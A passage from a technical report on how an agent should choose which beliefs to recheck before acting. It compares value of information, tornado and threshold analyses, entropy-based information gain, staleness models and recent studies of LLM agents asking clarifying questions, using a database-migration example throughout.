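*Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress*, a Swedish study, compares offering patients an app with not offering it, and its results closely resemble the migration's. On average, the app reduced costs by SEK 46,359 and added 0.0065 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life, with years in poor health counted at less than one). At SEK 500,000 per such year, the health gain is worth SEK 3,250. The 95% interval for that value runs from a loss of about SEK 11,000 to a gain of about SEK 17,500, so the average savings outweigh the health effect even at the bottom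 of the interval. The estimated value of knowing the health effect for certain is SEK 12.

The interval for costs extends to an increase of SEK 18,977, which would make the app a bad buy. Knowing the effect on costs for certain was worth SEK 4.9 million, evidently a total for all the patients concerned. An analyst using a tornado diagram with 95% ranges would also have concluded that costs were worth checking. If the diagram instead ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the cost estimate follows a bell curve, the cost bar would stop at a saving of roughly SEK 3,600. Neither bar would then cross the decision threshold, so the analyst would skip the check on costs.

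### Thresholds

Threshold analysis focuses on the choice rather than the outcome. For each assumption, the analyst looks for the value at which the best action changes and compares that value with the current estimate.

If p is the probability that the backup is incomplete and the other assumptions stay at their estimated odds, migrating is worth 138 − 1,000p. This reaches 0 at a threshold of 13.8%, well above the estimate of 5%. The threshold for the chance that a report is running is 49.3%, against an estimate of 20%. Waiting would become better if the speed gain fell short by more than 88, but the worst case is a shortfall of 80. The log path has no threshold, because migrating is worth 86 even if the path is certain to be wrong.

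An agent that uses thresholds only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. People who can't choose between 2% and 5% may still be quite sure that the probability is below 13.8%.

The same reasoning helps the agent decide whether to check. When p is below 13.8%, the agent migrates by default, and a perfect backup check is worth 862p. When p is above 13.8%, the agent waits by default, and the check is worth 138 × (1 − p) because it might show that migrating is safe. If the check costs 10, it is therefore worth making for any p between about 1.2% and 92.8%. This greatly weakens the objection that information values need probabilities nobody has. A rough estimate of p is often enough to decide whether a single check is worth its cost, although ranking two checks may take more precision.

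The check is worth most, about 119, when p is exactly at the threshold, so analysts are right to worry about estimates close to a threshold. But closeness is hard to compare across assumptions measured in different units. The backup's estimate is 8.8 percentage points from its threshold, while the speed gain's worst case is 8 units of value from its own. A small distance also means little if the true value can't be on the other side of the threshold, as with the speed gain.

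An analyst can see the crossings by drawing a spiderplot, which has a line for each input showing how the outcome changes over that input's range. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends using one alongside the tornado diagram, since a spiderplot gives more detail about fewer inputs.

### Felli and Hazen's comparison

James Felli and Gordon Hazen compared these methods with information values in medicine, where published decision analyses routinely include a sensitivity analysis. In *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (1998), they objected that existing measures reflect only how likely the decision is to change. In *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999), they sorted the conventional measures into those based on the distance from a threshold, the range of the outcome, and the probability that learning the truth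 would change the decision. They recommended the value of perfect information instead, because it equals that probability multiplied by the average gain when the decision changes.

In the migration, the report check has a 20% chance of changing the agent's choice and the backup check has a 5% chance, so a measure based on probability alone ranks the report check higher. This measure does not count the much larger loss that the agent avoids by discovering a bad backup.

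Felli and Hazen's 1999 test case was a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best option was surgery followed by radiation, which gave an expected 108 additional quality-adjusted weeks of life. The original team had used one-way and two-way threshold graphs to conclude that this choice was quite sensitive to how much the combined treatment improves disease-free survival. They judged it somewhat sensitive to the death rate in surgery, disease-free survival after surgery, and quality of life after each treatment.

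Felli and Hazen gave each parameter a probability distribution, based on the ranges and comments in the original article, and estimated the information values by simulation. Each of the five "sensitive" parameters was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. The most valuable parameter was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which the original team had not flagged. Knowing every parameter for certain was worth about six weeks.

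On this problem, the measures gave conflicting results for all five parameters that the original team had flagged, and for the one that mattered most. Felli and Hazen report that such false alarms are typical and that missed parameters are rarer. They cite their separate empirical study, in which conventional analyses usually overstated sensitivity.

The single miss is not entirely due to threshold analysis, because according to Felli and Hazen the original team never varied survival after radiation alone. That parameter affects only a rejected treatment, so an analyst who concentrates on the favoured option can easily leave it out.

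How much nine days matters depends on how many decisions the knowledge would serve. A trial that established one of these parameters could guide the treatment of every later patient, and a thousand patients gaining nine days each would gain about 25 years in total. Checking last night's backup helps an agent with only one migration. The agent should compare the value of a check with the time and resources it takes, and the percentage of the total at stake is little help in making that comparison.

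The methods sometimes agree. *Optimal sequence of tests for the mediastinal staging* models the order in which doctors should test how far a lung cancer has spread. Only the specificity of an ultrasound after a negative CT scan had more than a negligible information value. Specificity here means how reliably the ultrasound clears patients whose cancer has not spread. The ultrasound's specificities were also the parameters closest to their thresholds.

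### Varying all the assumptions together

A tornado diagram varies one assumption at a time, so it can miss combinations. Suppose a running report lowered the migration's value by 150 instead of 300. The report's bar would stop at 50 and the speed gain's bar at 120, both above 0. But if the report was running and the speed gain was low, the migration would be worth 200 − 150 − 80 = −30.

Global sensitivity methods deal with this by varying every input at once. *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis using Monte Carlo simulation* gives a practical method for medical decisions. For each input, the analyst uses the baseline estimate and one end of the 95% interval to set a probability distribution. A computer then draws a value for every input, calculates the result for each option, and repeats this many times. The analyst can see how often each option is best and which inputs the results depend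 on.

A common global measure uses variance, the average squared distance of the outcome from its mean. An input's importance is how much the variance would fall, on average, if the analyst knew that input's value. In the migration, the effects are independent and add up, so the calculation is short.

Backup: 0.05 × 0.95 × 1,000² = 47,500

Report: 0.20 × 0.80 × 300² = 14,400

Speed gain: 80² = 6,400

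Log path: 0.50 × 0.50 × 4² = 4

The backup accounts for about 70% of the total variance, the report for 21% and the speed gain for 9%. This measure improves on the tornado diagram because a rare failure counts for less than a common one of the same size. But the speed gain still gets a share, even though checking it is worth nothing. If the backup had a 2% chance of being incomplete, its variance would be 19,600 and it would still rank first, although the report would be the better check.

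Borgonovo and colleagues explain the mismatch by showing that the variance measure is itself an information value, but for someone who must forecast the outcome and is penalised by the squared error. Knowing the speed gain would improve a forecast of what the migration is worth, but an agent that only has to choose between migrating and waiting has no use for the better forecast.

### The tornado as a first screen

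Defenders of tornado diagrams can reply that nobody should treat them as the final ranking. SmartOrg uses them to shorten the list of inputs. A full analysis of seven inputs with three values each would have to cover 2,187 combinations. The analyst therefore keeps the inputs with the longest bars, fixes the rest at their base values, and then computes information values for the ones kept.

A tornado diagram takes less computation than estimating the information value of each input, but the difference seldom matters now. A tornado for the migration takes nine runs of the model. Lumina, the company behind the Analytica program, gives a formula for the number of runs needed to estimate each input's information value separately. For two actions and four assumptions, with ten values per assumption and 100 random samples, the formula gives 10,000 runs, which a computer can do in moments if the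 model is simple. Screening with a tornado diagram helps more when a single run is slow, or when a person has to supply each probability. An agent that can rule out the log path from its range alone doesn't have to ask anyone how likely the path is to be wrong.

A screen based only on the favoured option's chart may drop an assumption worth keeping. In SmartOrg's case, the future market share of a rival type of device has only the ninth-longest bar on the chart for the preferred instrument, with about 0.2% of the total squared bar length. On the chart for the runner-up, another new product, it has nearly 25%. Its information value was larger than the first chart would suggest, because good news about the runner-up could change the choice. SmartOrg kept this input because it drew a chart for every option. The migration needs only one chart because waiting is worth 0 whatever the facts.

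The safer rule is to drop an assumption when its full range cannot change the choice, however long its bar is. In the migration, this rule drops the speed gain and the log path and keeps the two assumptions worth checking. The rule can still lead to small mistakes. In the earlier variant with a base value of 190, the speed gain's bar would stop at 110, so the speed gain would seem unable to change the choice. But the bar leaves out the other risks, so the rule would drop a check worth 1.

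*Javelin Diagrams* describes a chart that keeps the tornado diagram's bars and adds, for each input, the probability of a changed decision and the value of information. These additions prevent a reader from assuming that a long bar marks an input worth checking. But an analyst needs the probabilities to draw the chart, so it can't serve as the low-effort first step.

### Planning when no numbers can be trusted

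A tornado diagram shows only assumptions that are in the model, and some plans have no model. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe a method for such cases, which RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. They call an assumption important if its failure would lead to significant changes in the plan, and vulnerable if some plausible event within the planning period would make it fail. In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar renames the important assumptions "load-bearing". Planners concentrate on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

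The test for importance is close to decision-relevance but requires no calculation. Dewar and colleagues do not count the presence of allies as an important assumption, because the Army would operate the same way if it sometimes fought alone, even though it had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing to fight alongside them. They do count the assumption that American long-range weapons would work, because the whole concept of operations depended on it. By the same test, the assumptions that the backup is complete and that no report is running are important in the migration, while those about the log path and the exact speed gain are not.

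Finding the assumptions takes most of the effort. Dewar and colleagues identified 23 assumptions behind the Army's plans, eight of them unstated. Of the examples they print, they considered only the unstated ones arguably important. An agent's belief that a deletion command affects only the test copy could easily be an unstated assumption of this kind.

To find out what might change, they told 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's role had become. The questions showed which changes the experts thought would matter. The team matched these changes with the list of assumptions and chose four pairs to study in detail.

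The method also gives planners options besides checking. They can watch for signposts, which are events that indicate an assumption is weakening. They can also take shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example of a dinner date, phoning to reserve a table is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow the neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedging action. For the migration, the agent could make a fresh backup just before starting, or keep the old database untouched until the new one has run for a week. Either might take less work than investigating last night's backup.

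Without numbers, however, planners have no obvious way to rank the assumptions that pass both tests. When the list is too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest cutting it by risk, roughly the importance of an assumption multiplied by its probability of failing. This requires the probabilities that the method was meant to avoid. In the migration, it also ranks the report above the backup, even though checking the backup is more valuable. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to delay such cuts as long as they can. Cold War planners, for example, could easily have dropped the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe from their list as too unlikely.

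The evidence that the method works is mostly anecdotal, because surprises that did not happen are hard to count. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 took continued economic growth for granted. The head of planning was surprised to hear this called an assumption and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

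## Recheck by uncertainty and information gain

An agent can also ignore the stakes and recheck whatever it is least sure of. It then needs only a probability for each belief, not a list of actions or values for outcomes. In the migration example, it could skip estimating the losses from a bad backup (1,000) and a wrong log path (4).

The other argument for this view is that an agent often doesn't know which decisions its beliefs will serve. The log path hardly matters to tonight's migration, but next month an engineer may need that file in a hurry. The expected value of information, calculated for a single decision, leaves out such later uses. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley defined a measure of information and applied it to experiments whose aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Statisticians now use his measure widely, for instance to design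 experiments, according to *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010).

### Entropy and information gain

Lindley built the measure on Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a probability distribution. If P(s) is the probability of possibility s, then

H = −Σₛ P(s) log₂ P(s).

The unit of entropy is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, and someone who halves the list with each yes-or-no question needs three questions to find the right one. A belief held with certainty has an entropy of 0.

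The expected information gain of a check is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the check:

information gain = H − Σₑ P(e) H(after result e).

A perfect check leaves no uncertainty, so its gain is the whole entropy of the belief. For the backup, which has a 5% chance of being incomplete, that is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.216 + 0.070 ≈ 0.29 bits.

| Assumption | Probabilities | Information gain from a perfect check | Value of a perfect check |
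|---|---|---|---|
| (c) Log path is right | 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| (d) Speed gain | 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| (b) No report is running | 80% and 20% | 0.72 bits | 30.4 |
| (a) Backup is complete | 95% and 5% | 0.29 bits | 43.1 |

Ranking the beliefs by information gain reverses their order by value. An agent that used information gain to choose a single check would choose the log path or the speed gain, and it would rank the backup last.

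The formula also applies to imperfect checks, such as the quick backup test from earlier, which flags 80% of incomplete backups and 10% of complete ones. A flag raises the probability that the backup is incomplete from 5% to 29.6%, so entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.88 bits. If the test doesn't flag the backup, entropy falls to 0.09 bits. The average entropy after the test is 0.135 × 0.88 + 0.865 × 0.09 ≈ 0.20 bits, a gain of about 0.09. A single result can therefore leave an agent less certain than before, although testing never increases entropy on average. The test provides half the value of a perfect check and just under a third of the information.

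### When the two orders agree

The least certain belief is also the most valuable one to check when each belief affects a separate decision and every mistake causes the same loss. Suppose an agent is correcting a list of customer records and loses an amount L for each record it gets wrong. If it thinks a record is right with probability p and can't check, it picks the likelier answer and is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A perfect check is therefore worth L times that smaller probability. Like entropy, this value is highest at p = 50% and falls as the agent becomes surer. The migration is different because all four assumptions affect one decision and the losses range from 4 to 1,000.

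Information gain is also an exact measure of a check's value to a forecaster who gives each possibility a probability and is scored by log₂ of the probability given to the true one. An honest forecaster expects to score −H, so a check raises the expected score by its information gain. As with variance, this makes it the right measure for a forecaster but not for an agent choosing between two actions.

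Entropy also depends on how finely the agent describes a belief. If the log path has a 50% chance of being wrong, the uncertainty is 1 bit when the agent only distinguishes right from wrong, but 2.5 bits when it also distinguishes eight equally likely folders that could be the right one instead. The loss from a wrong path is 4 in both cases. Ginebra (2007) notes in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that statisticians do not all agree on what counts as a valid measure of the information in an experiment.

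### Finding a broken component

Fault-finding suits the method because the whole task is to discover which explanation is true. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) presents the General Diagnostic Engine, a program that locates broken parts in electronic circuits. For each point where a technician could take a reading, the program lists the possible results and works out how probable each combination of faults would be after each result. It then recommends the reading that would leave the lowest expected entropy over those combinations, assuming that all readings cost the same.

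One of their examples is a circuit with three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) and two adders (A1 and A2). A1 adds the results of M1 and M2 to give the first output, and A2 adds the results of M2 and M3 to give the second. With the inputs they chose, each multiplier should give 6 and each output should be 12. Each component has a 1% chance of being faulty, so there is a 95% chance that all five work.

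At the start, no measurement is expected to give much information. The two outputs are slightly better to measure than the other points, because three components must all work for an output to be right. The technician measures the first output and gets 10. A1, M1 and M2, each previously given a 99% chance of working, now each have a 32.3% chance of being the only fault. The engine next recommends measuring the second output, since the leading explanations predict different values for it. It reads 12, which makes a fault in M2 unlikely and leaves A1 and M1 as the main suspects at 47.8% each. Measuring M1's output will distinguish between those two, and it reads 6, as it should. The probability that A1 alone is broken is now 94.2%.

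The diagnosis that A1 is faulty is wrong, because de Kleer and Williams had put faults in M2 and A2 that cancel out at the second output. Two more readings expose them, and the chance that A1 is faulty falls back to about 1%. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest stopping once the probability of an explanation approaches a threshold such as 90%. Following this rule would have led the technician to replace a working adder. They add that the threshold should be higher when a misdiagnosis would have serious consequences. The method can therefore choose measurements without assigning values to outcomes, but it needs those values to decide when to stop.

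Siddiqi and Huang, who later worked on the same problem, still call the engine's framework the state of the art and say it generally performs well.

### Language models that ask when they are unsure

In the simplest version, an LLM agent states how confident it is and asks or checks if its confidence is below a threshold. It can also use a threshold to decide when to stop asking. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping and film assistant that has five turns to find the item a user wants among 300. A language model proposes questions, and a planning program favours those with a high information gain. The assistant normally commits to an item once the entropy is below half its maximum and the most likely item has a probability of at least 80%.

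With the small model Qwen3-4B, Ling and colleagues' method found the right item in 82% to 90% of conversations, depending on product type. When they removed only information gain from the planner, the success rate fell by 8 to 9 percentage points. The whole task here is identification, as in fault-finding, so information is worth about as much as the method assumes.

A single confidence score can be low for different reasons. An agent shopping for a shirt should keep searching if it is unsure because many products look alike, but it should ask the user if it is unsure because they never mentioned a size. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the agent score its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request separately. The agent asks the user when its uncertainty about the request reaches 0.5 on a scale from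 0 to 1.

Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and simulated household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. The models included GPT-5.1, which is now a generation behind OpenAI's best. Matsnev measured the results by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the agent's questions that were about incomplete requests with the share of incomplete requests that led to a question. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 0.68 with separate scores and 0.39 with a single confidence score. On the shopping tasks, it was 0.46 and 0.18 respectively.

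These are large improvements over a low starting point. Half of the requests were incomplete, so an agent that asked about every request would score 0.67, about the same as the new method on household tasks and well above it on shopping tasks. GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete shopping requests. The extra scoring may also distract the agent. Average task success across all of Matsnev's benchmarks was 27.0% with separate scores and 28.6% with a single score.

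No threshold suited every model. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 48% to 4%. The same change improved DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88. Developers should not expect a threshold set for one model to work for another.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask questions instead of relying on its stated confidence. Their clarifier is a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, that works alongside the agent. After each tool call, it either asks the user a question or stays silent. During training, its reward for a question was how much the answer raised the log-probability it gave to the user's true goal. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average of this reward over possible goals and answers is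 the information gain. Silence earned a reward of 0, so a question that only added clutter scored lower than silence.

They trained the clarifier on simulated retail customers and tested it with five different agents on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. When the larger Qwen3-8B filled the same role without training, it asked more than twice as many questions and success fell slightly, to 23.0%. The trained clarifier's gain came mainly from the airline tasks, where success rose by an average of 5.4 points, or fewer than three tasks per agent.

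The result was modest partly because there was a limit to how much questions could help. When Deng and colleagues gave one of the agents the user's full goal at the start, it still succeeded on only 18.0% of tasks. It succeeded on 15.4% with the vague request alone and 17.8% with the clarifier, so the questions produced nearly all the improvement that the missing information could give that agent. However, the training method requires the user's true goal, which developers have for simulated customers but seldom for real ones.

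### EnvProbe and the structure of the task

The systems above ask people about their wishes. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies an agent that rechecks its beliefs about its surroundings, which is closer to this report's question. The system, EnvProbe, keeps a list of beliefs, such as whether a tool is available or a door is locked. The agent can use each step either to act or to check one belief and learn the truth about it.

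To choose a belief, EnvProbe adds up four numbers between 0 and 1:

- its importance to the task, as a fraction of the most important belief's weight
- how directly the next planned action depends on it
- its staleness, which is the estimated number of steps since the last check divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1
- the agent's uncertainty, which is 1 minus its stated confidence.

The agent checks the belief with the highest total score if that score passes a threshold and verification budget remains. Importance and dependency come from the structure of the task, while staleness and uncertainty are the agent's estimates. A belief the agent has just checked can therefore still score highly if the next action depends on it.

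Song and Cai built three simulated worlds in which facts change during a task. ToolDAGWorld has interdependent tools whose states change, ObjectStateWorld has objects that move and locks that open and close, and GraphNavWorld has a map whose routes change. The agent in all three was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that is far behind current ones.

In ToolDAGWorld, an agent that checked on a fixed schedule ended with 31.3% of its beliefs correct, compared with 43.1% for EnvProbe. EnvProbe's accuracy first fell below 60% after about 7.5 steps, compared with 1.7 on the fixed schedule. Song and Cai then removed parts of the score to see which ones mattered.

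| Parts of the score in use | Beliefs correct at the end |
|---|---|
| All four | 43.1% |
| All except importance | 27.1% |
| All except dependency | 31.0% |
| All except staleness | 40.5% |
| All except stated uncertainty | 48.8% |
| Importance and dependency only | 49.1% |

The structure of the task accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The agent ended with more correct beliefs without stated uncertainty than with it, and the best version used none of the agent's own estimates.

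More correct beliefs did not necessarily lead to more completed tasks. The agent completed 20.5% of the tasks with the full score but only 8.2% when Song and Cai removed uncertainty from it. They attribute the drop to belief repair, because every check uses a step that could have gone to the task. Accuracy over all beliefs is also a questionable target, because it gives the same weight to a belief that no action depends on as to one that could ruin the plan. In the two worlds with objects and routes, though, structure alone did better than the other practical methods on both accuracy and task success.

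Song and Cai also tried choosing which beliefs to recheck by stated uncertainty alone. They do not compare this directly with choosing by structure alone, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In the object and route worlds combined, choosing by uncertainty left the agent with 30.3% of its beliefs correct, about the same as the fixed schedule's 30.7%. In another comparison, apparently from different runs, it did worse than never checking, at 35.2% against 38.7%.

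The number of false beliefs corrected per check in the budget varied by method and world. In GraphNavWorld it was 0.46 for stated uncertainty, 0.49 for random choice and 0.91 for EnvProbe's full score. In ObjectStateWorld stated uncertainty did best, with 0.75 against EnvProbe's 0.31. EnvProbe scored zero in ToolDAGWorld, which Song and Cai attribute to limitations in the scoring. This makes the large accuracy gains there harder to interpret.

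Stated uncertainty probably won't help an agent much in choosing what to recheck, partly because some facts change without the agent's involvement. An agent can infer from its own actions that a tool's state has probably changed, but if someone else locks a door, nothing in the agent's history would make it doubt its belief that the door is unlocked.

These results favour task structure for this model and these worlds. A newer model might report its own uncertainty better. EnvProbe's designers also gave it the importance weights and the map of dependencies, which most agents lack. An agent working in a company would have to judge for itself which beliefs its next action depends on.

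### Signals that work for some items and not others

Developers with access to a language model can measure its uncertainty from its token probabilities as well as its stated confidence. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers can see how much more probable each token was than the alternatives. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, used these differences to decide which answers to verify when there is time to verify only some.

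The answers came from 500 short programming problems and 5,000 mathematics problems. Yang used Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B on both sets and GPT-4o-mini on the programming problems only. All three are small models from 2024 or 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

Yang divided the programming answers into four groups by the expected effort of checking them, estimated from the length of the problem. For Qwen3-8B, the uncertainty signal had a statistically significant correlation with errors only in the group with the second-highest effort, at 0.256. In the highest-effort group, 71.4% of the answers were wrong, but the correlation was only 0.157. With about 125 answers per group, that narrowly misses statistical significance, so the signal there may be weak rather than absent. GPT-4o-mini's correlation in that group was close to zero, at 0.059. For LLaMA3-8B, by contrast,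 the signal grew stronger as the effort rose.

A single threshold for all answers ignores these differences. On the programming problems, with a budget of 10% of the cost of checking everything, 51.1% of the GPT-4o-mini answers selected by a single threshold were wrong, compared with 51.3% under random selection and 59.2% with a separate threshold for each cost group. With a budget of 20%, separate thresholds raised the share of checks that found an error from 61.0% to 66.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 68.6% to 83.7% for LLaMA3-8B.

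Part of this improvement does not depend on the signal. In Qwen3-8B's most expensive group, separate thresholds increased the share of answers checked from 15.1% to 19.1%. The extra checks found more errors because most answers in the group were wrong. If a kind of belief has often been false, an agent should check it more, even when it cannot tell which beliefs of that kind are doubtful.

Grouping can also do harm. On the mathematics problems, it lowered the share of Qwen3-8B's checks that found an error, from 38.4% to 30.8% with the 20% budget and from 52.4% to 32.2% with the 10% budget. Yang proposes trying both methods on a sample of answers with known results and using separate thresholds only if they help. This avoided the loss on mathematics and kept most of the gains on programming, but someone has to verify the sample first.

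### Confident and false

An agent that checks only what it doubts will never check a false belief that it holds with confidence. According to Song and Cai, such an agent can find at most a fraction 1 − C/E of its false beliefs, where E is the number of false beliefs and C is the number of those whose stated uncertainty is too low to trigger a check. If it has 20 false beliefs and holds 15 of them confidently, it will find no more than five, however large its budget.

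Good calibration would reduce the problem, since only 1% of the beliefs an agent held with 99% confidence would then be false. But Matsnev found that GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its actual success rate on every benchmark, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the test and the method. Developers can recalibrate stated confidence against past results, but even a perfectly calibrated agent would check the backup last, because 95% is the right level of confidence for it.

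The best reply comes from the General Diagnostic Engine, which shows that an agent can find a belief false without doubting it directly. The engine gave every component a 99% probability of working, yet one wrong reading was enough to cast doubt on three of them. The engine had good reason to choose that reading, because an output depends on several components. Measuring it tests several confident beliefs at once, so it is more likely to give a surprising result than a test of any one of them. An agent could similarly rehearse the migration on a copy of the database. A failure would cast doubt on all the beliefs behind the migration script, including some that nobody had listed.

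This reply works only if the agent keeps track of which beliefs depend on which, and if a contradiction appears in time. The engine had a complete model of its circuit, but LLM agents have no such model of a company's systems, and they can overlook contrary evidence, as Chao and colleagues found. Some false beliefs are discovered only when they cause damage, as when an agent runs a deletion command on the wrong volume. Because the agent is confident in such a belief, it needs some other reason to check it, such as the size of the possible loss or the age of the record.

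## Recheck by how fast the world changes

The passage of time can give an agent reason to doubt a belief it holds confidently. Gu describes a coding agent with a note of which file contains the data loader. After a programmer reorganises the code, the note is wrong, but its wording hasn't changed and a search of the agent's memory still ranks it highly. Gu calls this failure "stale-but-confident".

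On this view, an agent should recheck each belief on a schedule that matches how fast the fact changes, since some facts change within minutes and others last for years. Gu proposes that an agent trust a memory less the longer it has gone unchecked, and that it regularly compare its memories with the live environment. To draw up a schedule, the agent needs only the date of each belief's last check and an estimate of how often such facts change, not a list of actions or a value for each outcome.

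### How doubt grows with time

Take a fact that can be in one of two states, such as a tool that is online or offline. Let λ be the rate at which the fact flips away from its recorded state, and μ the rate at which it flips back. A rate of 0.02 per day means roughly a 2% chance of a flip on any one day. If q is the probability that the record is now false, then flips away raise q in proportion to 1 − q, and flips back lower it in proportion to q:

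rate of change of q = λ(1 − q) − μq = λ − (λ + μ)q.

The doubt stops growing when this is zero, at q∞ = λ/(λ + μ). Solving the equation gives the doubt after t days without new evidence:

q(t) = q∞ + (q(0) − q∞) e^(−(λ + μ)t).

With both rates at 0.02 per day, q∞ is 50%. A belief that the agent verified today has q(0) = 0, so in ten days

q(10) = 0.50 × (1 − e^(−0.4)) ≈ 16.5%.

If the fact never flipped back, the figure would be similar, at 18.1%. The difference is much larger after 100 days, when the doubt is 49% with flips back and 86% without them. An agent that ignores flips back will therefore come to treat every old belief as almost certainly false, when it may only have stopped knowing either way. Setting μ near zero is reasonable for a customer's address, which could change to any of thousands of others and seldom changes back.

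A memory that depends on several facts goes stale faster than any one of them. If it depends on three independent facts, each with an 83.5% chance of still being true after ten days, the chance that at least one is false by then is 1 − 0.835³, or about 42%.

### Which web pages to revisit

Search engines have a similar problem, because they store copies of pages that change without notice. Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how to divide a limited number of visits among pages. They assumed that each page changes at random moments but at a steady average rate λ, and that a copy is wrong from the page's next change until the next visit. If a program visits the page f times a day at regular intervals, the share of time for which the copy is correct is

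freshness = (1 − e^(−λ/f)) / (λ/f).

If a program visits a page as often as the page changes, the program's copy is correct only 63% of the time. To reach 80%, the program must visit more than twice as often as the page changes.

Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that visiting pages in proportion to how often they change never gives better average freshness than visiting all pages equally often, whatever the mix of change rates. They explain the result with two pages, one that changes nine times a day and one that changes once. To keep the arithmetic simple, they assume that the fast page changes exactly once in each ninth of a day and the slow page exactly once each day, at unknown moments.

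Suppose there is time for one visit a day. A visit to the slow page at midday has a 1/2 chance of coming after that day's change. If it does, the copy is correct for the remaining half day, so the expected gain is 1/4 of a day. A visit to the fast page in the middle of one of its intervals also has a 1/2 chance of coming after the change, but the copy then stays correct for only 1/18 of a day. The expected gain is 1/36 of a day, a ninth as much.

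When more visits are available, some should go to the fast page. With ten a day, the best split found is seven for the fast page and three for the slow one. Five each is almost as good, and the proportional split of nine and one is worse than both.

Their next example has five pages and five visits a day. They compare the goal of keeping as many copies correct as possible with the goal of keeping the average age of the copies low. A copy's age is the time since the page changed, or zero if the copy is still correct.

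| Changes per day | Best visits per day for correctness | Best visits per day for low age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.09 |

If the goal is to keep copies correct, the page that changes most often gets no visits, because its copy stays correct for only a fifth of a day on average after a visit, and the same visit is more useful on another page. If the goal is low age, that page gets slightly more visits than the others, because a copy that nobody refreshes becomes ever more outdated. The advice to give up on fast-changing pages therefore depends on treating a copy an hour out of date as no better than one a year out of date.

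Cho and Garcia-Molina also downloaded about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. About 23% of the pages changed more than once a day. They used these data to predict how three schedules would perform on a collection of 100 million pages, with an average of one visit per page per month. Proportional visits would keep 12% of the copies correct, equal visits 57% and the best schedule 62%. Nearly all of the benefit would come from avoiding the proportional schedule, which would give most of the visits to the pages that change fastest.

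A search engine has to keep its copies correct at all times because a user may want any page at any moment, but an agent often knows when it will use a belief and can check just before. Suppose somebody is editing a shared file 20% of the time, in sessions that average one hour with gaps that average four. If the agent finds the file free, the formula gives a 0.4% chance that somebody is editing it a minute later. Three hours later the chance is 19.5%, almost the same as the 20% chance without a check. Facts that change quickly are therefore bad candidates for scheduled checks, but they can be very good ones for a check just before use.

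Freshness also gives every page the same weight. *Optimal Crawling Strategies for Web Search Engines* suggests measuring embarrassment instead, which is how often a user clicks on a search result and finds that it is wrong. An outdated page that nobody opens then does not count. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) also uses hints that a page has changed, and allows for some of them being wrong.

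### Reconsidering a plan in Tileworld

When the world changes, an agent may have to reconsider its plan as well as its beliefs, which also takes time from the task. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared bold agents, which finish the current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They tested both in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent moves tiles into holes while objects appear and disappear, and found that committing to a plan can be effective.

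In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer version of Tileworld, with several kinds of goal and a fuel supply to maintain. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent, which reconsidered least often, scored higher than the least committed one at every rate. Its lead grew and then shrank as the world sped up, and was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates.

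Pollack explains that as the world changes faster, an agent loses more by stopping to reconsider and also by missing good new options. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to think about them, so reconsidering does little harm. As the world speeds up, there are more options and less time, so an agent that keeps stopping to think falls behind. At still higher speeds, the agent can complete only a few tasks anyway. Missing a good new option then does more harm, and a committed agent misses more of them.

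The Tileworld experiment is only loosely comparable to rechecking, because its agents spend time thinking about changes they have already perceived, whereas a check gathers new evidence. Still, the experiment shows that a faster-changing world does not automatically justify more interruptions.

### How ERRAND decides when to check

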